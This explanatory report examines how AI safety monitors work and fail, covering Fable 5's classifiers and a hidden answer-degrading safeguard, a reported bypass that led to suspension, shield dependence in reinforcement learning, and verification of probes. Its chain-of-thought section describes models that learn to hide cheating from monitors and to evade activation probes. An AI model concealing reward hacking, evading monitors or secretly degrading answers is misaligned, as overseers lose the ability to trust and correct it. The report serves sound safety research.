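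Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, so the system card reports no cyber scores for Fable. But if the average alarm comes after 27 turns, Opus may continue work that Fable, the stronger model, has begun. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations when flagged answers were blocked without a fallback, which suggests that the early turns contribute little. A test with the fallback switched on would give more direct evidence.

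Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to get help with short cyber tasks. The attacker completed 5% of them with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards. Anthropic had picked tasks that weaker models could usually do, so the difference comes from the safeguards, not ability. The comparison doesn't show how much of the protection came from the classifiers and how much from the model's own refusals. Running the same attacks on Mythos 5 would have separated the two.

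On a broad test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas, the classifiers made almost no difference. The model responded harmlessly to 97.09% of requests without them and 96.94% with them, a gap within the margin of error. This is unsurprising because the classifiers cover only a few subjects.

In a companion test, Fable refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, although at launch it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The test probably didn't count a request as refused if Opus answered it. If so, a refusal rate doesn't include the false alarms of a monitor that reroutes requests, and the operator has to count reroutings separately.

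### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which Anthropic did not intend users to see. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would answer these requests itself rather than fall back to another model, but the system would make its answers less effective by modifying the prompt, using steering vectors or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

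A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations to push its answers in a particular direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* is a family of methods that includes LoRA. Both change what the model computes for a flagged request, even if the original weights remain in storage. An operator can switch either one off without retraining the model, but while it is on, the user is in effect using a different model.

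Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the developers most willing to break those terms would gain the most.

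In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in a later post, Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the safeguard. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one, the company said, could target requests more narrowly and be deployed quickly with very few false positives.

The critics objected to different parts of this plan. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, considered a model that secretly gives worse answers misaligned by definition. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its strongest model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

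Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go openly to an Opus model, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests do. The change answers Lambert's objection but not Howard's or Willison's, because the restriction remains.

Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder for outsiders to test. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard intervened, so they can't report a false alarm. Independent researchers measuring the model's abilities would have the same problem. It would have been very hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check the low false-positive rate the company expected. Anthropic's argument about probing does have some force, since every visible alarm gives an attacker information.

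### Suspension and return

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass should not lead to a widely used model being recalled, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the government's side is harder to assess.

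Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not harmful cyber requests in general. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

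Anthropic says it designed Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this *safety margin*, a small classifier error is more likely to let through a harmless request than a dangerous one. Anthropic says the Amazon finding falls within this margin because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

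The published accounts describe a change to the monitor and mention none to the model. The Free Press Journal also reports the suspension and return, but it relies on Anthropic's statements. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a comparison of the weights, so the evidence that they stayed the same is Anthropic's description.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Reported change to the underlying model |
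|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Intervention for frontier AI development, from hidden to visible | None |
| 12 June | Users covered, with access suspended for everyone | None |
| 1 July | Cyber classifier, with access to Fable 5 restored | None |
| 7 August | Rules and classifier for biology | None |
| 1 September | Safeguards for the new Fable 5.1 | New model |

The August update loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, about 85% less often. Requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to it.

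An operator could achieve the same reduction just by raising the threshold. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 3, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.17 cuts the false-positive rate by 85%, from 10% to 1.5%, but the share of harmful requests caught falls from 96% to 80%. Retraining can avoid this loss if it better separates harmful from harmless requests. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but gives no miss rate.

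For the next release, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the rules now allow users to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Because both the rules and the model changed, the figure doesn't isolate an improvement in the classifier. Anthropic again released the model in two forms with different safeguards, as its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains.

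### Who can remove a monitor

Whoever hosts a closed model controls its monitors, because every request passes through the host's systems. Customers can't switch off Fable's classifiers, although some developers can choose what happens after an alarm. The host can also remove safeguards for its own tests, as Anthropic did to measure Fable's cyber abilities.

The host gives approved customers a version with particular safeguards removed. At launch, members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, could use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The host can therefore approve a customer for one kind of work without giving them access to everything the model can do.

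Approved customers may still face other checks. At launch, Anthropic required all traffic to both models to be stored for 30 days, which lets it look for misuse that spans many requests. Storage doesn't stop a harmful answer, but it can help the host identify a customer who abuses the exemption.

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use a monitor with it. External classifiers and probes have their own weights, so downloading the model they protect doesn't automatically install them. The developer can supply a guard model and require its use in the licence, but the protected model works without it. The only safeguards that come with the download are those trained into the model's weights.

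Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would be in much the same position. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Access tiers therefore depend on securing the weights as well as vetting customers.

### Should safeguards be removable?

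Monitors should be removable partly so that the model can be tested without them. Evaluators who can only use the guarded system may mistake a blocked response for a lack of ability and underestimate what an attacker could do after bypassing the monitor or stealing the model. Comparing the same weights with and without the monitor also shows what effect the monitor has, which is much harder to establish when the safeguard is trained into the model.

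Removable safeguards also suit work that is dangerous only when certain people do it. A company that defends a power grid may need to know whether a flaw is exploitable, and a criminal may ask the same question in the same words. A classifier given only the request can't reliably tell them apart, but the host can check who the customer is before removing the safeguard. As a similar case in biology, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose development involved isolating toxic components of snake venom. If the model were trained to refuse all such work, legitimate researchers couldn't use it for that work either.

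A separate monitor is also quicker to correct. Anthropic deployed a new cyber classifier less than three weeks after the suspension, without reporting any change to the model. Anthropic also says it was able to release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months, because it started with a very broad biology classifier instead of waiting for a more precise one. The earlier release benefits users in other fields, but it also puts a highly capable model in public use sooner, with its dangerous abilities intact behind the monitor.

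The main argument against relying on removable safeguards is that if the monitor fails, an attacker gets the help of the full model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get help with several steps of a longer task, but they couldn't yet reliably complete one. A model that had never learned the dangerous skill would give attackers less help, but it would also be less useful to defenders.

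Exempting some customers from a monitor adds risk, because an approved customer may misuse its access or have its password stolen, and the risk grows with each new customer. The operator may also face commercial pressure to loosen a classifier that annoys users. If it publishes only the fall in false alarms, outsiders can't judge the effect of the change. An operator that removes or loosens a safeguard for some users should therefore also publish the change in the miss rate and keep a record of who has access.

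The case for removable safeguards is strongest when the host can keep the weights secure, verify its customers and withdraw access quickly. None of this is possible once the weights are public. Some people will then run the model without its external monitors, so a developer considering an open release has to assess it that way.

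## What happens when a model trained with a monitor loses it

A model trained with a monitor may behave quite differently when the monitor is removed, because the monitor helped to create the conditions under which the model learned. If the monitor was added after training, an operator can switch it off and get the original model back.

### Why a learner can come to rely on a shield

If a shield replaces an unsafe action during reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward for the replacement.

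Suppose a car is close to a wall, and the agent can either brake or accelerate. Braking earns 1 point, and hitting the wall loses 100.

| Training condition | Reward for choosing to brake | Reward for choosing to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1 | −100 |
| Shield silently brakes instead | 1 | 1 |
| Shield brakes instead and deducts 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Let p be the probability that the agent accelerates, and let the agent control it through a parameter θ, with p = σ(θ). Its average reward is p × r(accelerate) + (1 − p) × r(brake), and this changes with θ at the rate

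p(1 − p) × (r(accelerate) − r(brake)).

With silent correction the two rewards are equal, so the rate is zero and an agent that starts at p = 0.5 stays there. If someone then removes the shield, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. With the penalty, the rate is −0.5 × p(1 − p), which pushes p towards zero. p has to get very close to zero before the shield is removed, because even at p = 0.01 the crashes would cancel out everything the agent earns by braking.

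*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses the term *action aliasing* for what happens when a monitor replaces several unsafe actions with the same safe one, so that they all earn identical returns. The problem also arises when developers build the correction into the agent and pass the learning signal through it, and the paper proposes a penalty-like remedy for that case.

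Silent correction can also make the unsafe choice more attractive. If the shield brakes later and harder than the agent would, the car arrives sooner, and choosing to accelerate might earn 1.2 points. The agent then learns to accelerate every time and leave the braking to the shield. A penalty of 0.1 would not change this, since accelerating would still earn 1.1.

### The 880-agent experiment

The main evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random starts per configuration, and tested each finished agent 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

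The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

The monitors intervened either by switching to a fallback, as in Simplex, or by making the smallest permitted correction, as a safety filter does. An *explicit* monitor decided when to intervene using a safe set that engineers had defined beforehand, while an *implicit* one simulated what the fallback could still achieve. The table gives averages for two-dimensional docking with PPO, a common learning algorithm. The bottom two rows are ranges because Hamilton and colleagues repeated those tests alongside each monitor.

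| Monitor during training | Penalty | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps over a limit, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | No | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Explicit switch | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Implicit switch | No | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Implicit switch | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Explicit filter | No | 96% | 23% | 127 of 137 |
| Explicit filter | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 of 391 |
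| Implicit filter | No | 96% | 19% | 115 of 124 |
| Implicit filter | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 of 364 |
| None | No | 49–73% | 20–47% | about 137 of 314 |
| None | Yes, for speeding | 67–91% | 68–93% | about 1 of 740 |

Performance fell most in agents trained with a filter that corrected their actions without telling them. These agents docked in 96% of tests with the filter and in about a fifth without it. Penalizing each intervention reduced the drop, but the filter-trained agents still broke the speed limit on about 40% of steps without the filter.

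The success rate can hide such violations. Agents trained with the explicit switch and no penalty docked almost as often without the monitor as with it, but they were speeding for two-thirds of the flight. Only two training setups in the table produced agents that docked reliably and kept to the limits without a monitor: the explicit switch with a penalty, and no monitor with a penalty for speeding.

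A monitor helps agents that act unsafely, whether or not they trained with it, so a gap between success rates with the monitor on and off does not prove that training with it caused the gap. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents trained with a monitor. However, in the implicit-switch test, agents trained without a monitor or a penalty docked 73% of the time with the monitor on and 27% with it off.

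The penalised agents show the effect of training more clearly. Those trained without a monitor exceeded the speed limit on about one step per flight, while those trained with a filter exceeded it on about 150 once it was removed. The size of the penalty may explain much of this difference. An agent lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, but only 0.001 for each intervention. An agent trained with the implicit filter relied on it for about 205 steps per flight, losing a total of 0.2 points, and finished roughly 240 steps sooner than an agent trained alone. Docking earned 1 point, and the algorithm weighted early rewards more heavily than late ones, so relying on the filter was probably worth the lost points. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

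They recommend the explicit switch for training because it intervenes only at the last moment and leaves the agent more freedom to explore. Their scores suggest another reason for its success. A good flight earned between 2 and 2.6 points, but agents trained with this switch and no penalty averaged −22.5 even with the monitor on. Interventions account for only 0.24 of that, so the craft must have spent much of the flight above the speed limit, which the switch evidently did not enforce reliably. Agents that trained with the switch and a penalty may therefore have received the full deduction for speeding, which a more effective monitor would have prevented.

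The results also varied by task. Agents trained with the implicit switch and a penalty came to depend on it in the two-dimensional docking task but not in the three-dimensional one, where they docked in 89% of tests with it and 92% without. In three dimensions, the implicit filter intervened on every step, and agents docked 3% of the time with it on and 80% without it. On the pendulum, most PPO agents never triggered the monitor and did no worse without it.

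One training method did badly almost everywhere. It recorded the monitor's corrected action as if the agent had chosen it, so the agent never learned what its own choice would have led to. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the monitor, but for an average of only 65 without it. In the docking tasks, they hardly ever succeeded with or without the monitor.

Chance also had a large effect on the results. Ten agents trained without a monitor but with a penalty should perform about the same in each repetition, yet their success rate without the monitor ranged from 68% to 93%. The difference between 77% and 89% in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between one violation and 150 could not. Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was less common with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. That finding is weak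 for docking, because SAC agents docked in at most 11% of tests, so their success rate had little room to fall. Their scores often did fall steeply when the monitor was turned off.

### Policies designed around a shield

Sometimes developers intend the agent to work with its shield permanently. In the May 2026 study by Haroon and colleagues, the controllers choose how long to hold each command, and longer intervals reduce communication. The shield sets the safety limits, and the controller is meant to perform as well as possible within them. During training, the controller lost 100 points for each override.

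Haroon and colleagues then trained controllers without the shield or the penalty.

| Machine | Mean interval, trained with both | Mean interval, trained with neither | Steps overridden when trained with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.37% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.04% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 1.96% |

The intervals were 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter without the shield and penalty, and the planar quadrotor's sideways deviation tripled. Together, the shield and penalty helped these agents learn, but the ablation removed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. It also compares agents that were trained differently, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone switched off the shield around a finished controller.

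The override rates give some indication of how a controller would perform without its shield. If the shield never intervenes during a flight, the flight would have gone the same way without it. The controller for the three-dimensional quadrotor needed no intervention in the main test, with 30% more or less mass, or with external disturbances, so it could have completed all of those flights alone.

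The pendulum controller looked just as independent on the normal machine, where it triggered almost no overrides. When the pendulum had only 70% of its usual mass, the shield intervened on 30% of steps, and every run stayed safe. An operator who had already removed the shield because it never seemed to do anything would not have had that protection.

A penalty can't prevent dependence on the shield if the agent has no safe alternative. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.40 s and let the controller choose only the command, the shield intervened on 81% of steps despite the penalty, so the fallback supplied most of the commands.

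Haroon and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the shield with a penalty that grew if the controller broke the safety condition too often. The planar quadrotor still exceeded the tilt limit on 35% of steps, while the three-dimensional one never did. The nearly perfect record of Hamilton and colleagues' penalised agents therefore may not carry over to other tasks. Developers who want the option of removing a shield need to test the finished agent without it in simulation, under both normal and changed conditions, and count violations as well as completed tasks.

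### Training a language model against its monitor

The penalty for spacecraft works because the monitor measures speed directly, and the spacecraft can avoid an intervention only by flying more slowly. A monitor for a language model usually estimates something it can't measure, such as whether the model intends to cheat. If alarms reduce the reward, the model can increase it either by behaving better or by setting off fewer alarms while behaving just as badly.

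Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Suppose a model solves 60% of its programming tasks honestly but could pass every test by cheating. It earns 1 point for passing, and developers consider deducting 1 point whenever the monitor finds cheating in the chain of thought.

| Behaviour | Average reward, alarms ignored | Average reward, alarms cost 1 point |
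|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning reveals it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning does not reveal it | 1 | 1 |

If training ignores the monitor's alarms, it gives the model no incentive to conceal cheating, and the monitor can catch it. If training deducts reward for alarms, concealed cheating becomes the most rewarding behaviour unless the monitor still catches enough of it. When the monitor catches a share m of concealed cases, concealed cheating earns 1 − m on average, so honest work, which earns 0.6, earns more only when m is above 0.4. Whether such training helps therefore depends on how accurate the monitor remains while the model adapts to it, which can't be determined from a miss rate measured before training.

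*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a limited amount of training against a chain-of-thought monitor improved the model's behaviour. With too much of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning.

Models can also learn to evade monitors that read activations, but some of these monitors held up better. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner trained language models to avoid detection by probes while keeping their outward behaviour the same. Probes that judged tokens one by one were highly vulnerable, and models that learned to avoid one such probe could often avoid others they had not been trained against. Probes that used the highest score in the text, or weighted tokens by attention, remained robust. This is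 encouraging for production systems that combine scores in similar ways, although the result covers only the models and training that Gupta and Jenner tried.

OpenAI has also accidentally exposed chains of thought to this pressure. During reinforcement learning, *graders*, often language models, score a model's work, which affects its reward. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI examined the affected models and concluded that the incidents were less worrying than they might have been, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI still expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

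OpenAI's stated practice is to keep monitoring separate from the training reward. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also call for live monitoring of agents during training, with alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run. A monitor can therefore stop a run without its output becoming part of the reward.

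This separation removes the direct incentive to write innocent-looking reasoning, but perhaps not every indirect one. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can change both. Developers who discard every run that triggers the monitor also select for reasoning that doesn't trigger it, even if no grader ever reads the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now evaluates *monitorability*, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. This requires tasks on which developers can determine whether the model misbehaved without relying on the monitor. Counting alarms is not enough, because the number can fall either when a model stops cheating or when it learns to conceal it.

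## Inspecting and verifying a monitor that was itself learned

A falling number of alarms is ambiguous, so an inspector may want to examine the monitor itself. How much the inspector can learn this way depends on the kind of monitor. Suppose the company with the invoice agent uses three monitors: a written rule that blocks payments to accounts missing from the supplier list, a probe for fraudulent requests, and a guard model that explains its verdicts.

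An inspector can use the rule to work out the verdict for any account number, including numbers nobody has tested. The remaining doubts are about things outside the rule, such as whether the list is correct and whether the software reads the right number from the payment call.

If the probe reads 4,096 activations, it consists of 4,097 numbers. An inspector can use them to calculate the exact score for any set of activations, but can't tell from the numbers alone which requests will score highly. That also depends on how the protected model turns text into activations, so the inspector has to run requests through the model. The highest-scoring requests may suggest what the probe detects, and the inspector can test that guess with pairs of requests that differ in only one respect.

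The guard model's explanations are the easiest to read but the weakest guide to future verdicts. Each explanation concerns a single case, and the model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its verdict. An inspector can still test the reason by changing the input. If the explanation for flagging a message is that it contains bank details, deleting those details should change the verdict. This check is worth making because guard models often kept their verdicts when Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted the violated rule from the policy.

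### Why 48 examples reveal little about a probe

A probe that classifies all its training examples correctly may have learned nothing general. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained linear probes to separate 24 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square, from 24 matched questions on other topics. In Qwen3-8B, each question produced 4,096 activations per layer. The probes classified all 48 questions correctly at every layer tested.

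Probes that separated food questions from technology questions did equally well, so the perfect score was no evidence that the model treats political topics specially. Frank then assigned the 48 labels at random, 200 times. From layer 3 onwards, the probes still matched the random label of every training question.

A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless the points lie on one line. With four points, some divisions are impossible. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can produce any division of up to 4,097 points, unless the points are arranged unusually. Forty-eight questions can be labelled in 2⁴⁸ ways, about 280 trillion, and a probe can fit practically any of them.

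Testing on questions left out of training distinguishes probes trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. Probes trained on random labels got about 50% of these questions right, the same as guessing. With true labels, accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% across eight models. Frank also trained probes on five of the six political topics and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy was 94% to 100%, but he chose the best layer for each model using the same results, and two of the topics had only one sensitive question each.

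The probes had therefore learned something the sensitive questions share, but it may not be political sensitivity. A probe that merely recognised references to China might also pass these tests. Testing the probes on harmless questions about Chinese food or geography would help distinguish these two possibilities.

Frank ranks the evidence for a probe in four ascending levels: separation of the training examples, success on new categories, experiments that alter the model's activations, and an analysis of what goes wrong. In three of four models, removing the direction that distinguished the sensitive questions replaced censored answers with accurate ones. This is good evidence that the direction affects those models' answers. A monitor doesn't strictly need such evidence, because a signal can predict harm without causing it, but it does need to be tested on new categories.

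Anthropic's researchers trained one of their probes on about 70,000 prompts. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations would almost certainly fail to fit random labels on that many examples, so high training accuracy would be stronger evidence of a real pattern than it would be with few examples. It still wouldn't show which feature of the prompts the probe relies on.

### Three claims about a correct monitor

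People who call a monitor correct may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor computes its function correctly | The deployed software produces the score that the weights define | Software tests and proofs about the code |
| The function matches the written requirement | Every input of a specified kind scores above the threshold | Neural-network verification, if the requirement is precise enough |
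| The requirement captures the harm | Preventing what the requirement forbids prevents the losses people care about | Incident reports, expert review and tests of the whole system |

The supplier-list rule can satisfy the first two claims perfectly and still let the agent pay the right supplier twice.

A good model can still fail as a monitor by returning no valid score. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked reasoning models to score texts for harm with a limit of 16 output tokens. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. The surrounding software treated each empty reply as a default score instead of an error. Leong recommends counting empty replies as failures, and an operator can easily check for them while the monitor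 runs.

Generating a monitor automatically from a formal requirement makes the second claim easier to support. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that an inspector can trace such a monitor back to the requirement, but that the monitor still depends on the system correctly recognising the events the requirement mentions.

### What neural-network verification can prove

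Neural-network verification checks whether the learned function meets the requirement. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes a verifiable property as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. For a car's monitor, the property might be that the score reaches the threshold whenever the speed is between 19 and 20 m/s and the gap is less than 27 m. A proof covers all of these inputs, which testing cannot do.

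One common method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. If a neuron computes 2a − c, where a lies between 0 and 1 and c between 0.5 and 1, its value lies between −1 and 1.5. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has bounds on the output. The bounds may be wider than necessary because a and c might never reach their extremes together. If they are too wide to prove the property, it may still be true, and the verifier can try again with smaller ranges of input.

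*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, about 4,400 weights. The network assigns a danger value to each state of a simulated oscillator with two state variables. It counts as a valid safety certificate only if the danger value never rises on average from one step to the next.

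They proved that the network violates this condition. In one state, the danger value is at most 0.1266. The next state depends on random noise, so they divided the possible noise into 400 equal cells, bounded the network's output in each and averaged the bounds. This showed that the expected danger value after one step is at least 0.1328, about 5% higher. One such state is enough to disprove the certificate, while proving it valid would require covering every safe state.

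*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for proofs of that kind. The verifier divides the states into small regions and, in each, replaces the network, its rate of change and the machine's equations of motion with simpler upper and lower bounds. If the bounds satisfy the safety condition, so does every state in the region. Otherwise the verifier divides the region again. The method handles larger networks than earlier exact solvers, but the computation still grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are right, just as the braking proof assumes a dry road.

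A monitor can reduce the work of verifying a neural certificate by checking it during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate only over the states the system could reach within a short time. In a satellite rendezvous case study, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifying networks with more than a few million neurons remains a challenge. A monitor that reads text is also hard to verify because nobody can write "harmful request" as a range of inputs.

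Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both difficulties in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three toxic-text classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step, which works like a linear probe. They used 10,000 known harmful texts instead of a written definition of harm, and drew boxes around the activations these texts produced. They then checked whether every point in a box scored above the threshold.

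This check is simple because each activation contributes separately to the score. For a box where activation i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible logit is

Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The earlier probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.5, b = −1 and a threshold of 0.7. Two harmful texts with activations (2, −1) and (1, 1) score 0.82 and 0.73, so the probe catches both. The smallest box around these two activations also contains the point (1, −1), which scores 0.5, below the threshold. Verification therefore fails, even if no text produces that point.

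Every box that Kezins and colleagues tested failed in this way, for all three classifiers. They call the failures safety holes, but they can't identify a text that corresponds to any of them. A box in thousands of dimensions has a huge number of corners, and most are probably far from the activations of any real text. The result rules out a guarantee for these boxes, but it doesn't show that the classifiers miss any particular request.

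Even a successful proof would have had limited value. In a separate test, a single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the harmful texts that were not used to draw it. The researchers also fitted probability distributions to the harmful examples and reported certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures apply to the fitted distributions, and real harmful texts may be distributed differently.

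### What a test without misses establishes

When nobody can write the requirement precisely, the main alternative is to test the monitor on labelled examples. Suppose a monitor catches all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of that result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If the miss rate p is 0.1%, the probability of a test without misses is about 5%. A higher miss rate would make that result even less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. For n test cases without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n.

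| Misses in 3,000 tests | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

To lower the bound to 0.01%, the operator would need to run about 30,000 harmful test cases without the monitor missing one. Such cases are scarce, and people may have to write and label them.

The tests must also be independent. If a team writes 30 harmful requests and rewords each 100 times, it has 3,000 texts, but the monitor may treat all versions of a request alike. The 3,000 texts could then provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, for which the bound is 9.5%. The calculation also fails if developers keep adjusting the monitor until it passes, because they have fitted it to the test.

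The bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose the monitor misses 0.05% of harmful requests written in one language and 10% of those that mix two. A test with only single-language requests may find no misses. If a fifth of harmful requests later mix languages, the miss rate will be about 2% (0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 10%), even though neither the monitor nor the protected model has changed.

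An adaptive attacker violates the assumption further, because an attacker who finds one request that the monitor misses can send it every time, making the miss rate 100% for that attacker. Paid attack tests therefore measure how much effort a particular group needed to find a weakness, and no formula converts that effort into a miss rate for other attackers.

Developers can build some caution into a monitor by learning ranges instead of single probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of each transition between system states as an interval. If the learned interval for a vehicle entering the runway is 1% to 3%, the monitor uses whichever value in it gives the highest risk. The researchers prove that such a monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same sensors, provided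 the true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals. The guarantee would not apply if the true probability of a vehicle entering the runway were 5%.

### Conformal thresholds

A sampling bound applies to a threshold already chosen, while *conformal* methods set the threshold to keep the error probability below a target. For example, an operator who wants to miss at most 1% of harmful requests can take 999 labelled ones not used in training, sort them by monitor score, and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.

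If the next harmful request comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the request only if its score falls in the lowest ten places, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. This argument works for any monitor, however complicated or inaccurate, but a poor monitor needs a threshold so low that it also flags many harmless requests.

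The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 requests that the operator might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.6%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than 1% should use the fifth-lowest score instead. *Conformal risk control* extends the method from counting misses to other losses, for example by giving more weight to misses that could cause more damage.

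Like the sampling bound, a conformal guarantee fails when the requests change. Leong's study tested whether a system could notice a change and adapt without new labels. The system compared the latest 100 or 200 scores of a safety classifier with earlier ones, and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. In 694 of 800 tests, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on an unchanged control stream. Each change was easy to notice, though, because a stream of harmless prompts abruptly became mostly harmful.

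When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The method also missed the change in 38 of 40 tests that used 22 attacks designed to make the classifier's scores look harmless, because it monitors those scores and can't detect a problem that leaves them looking normal.

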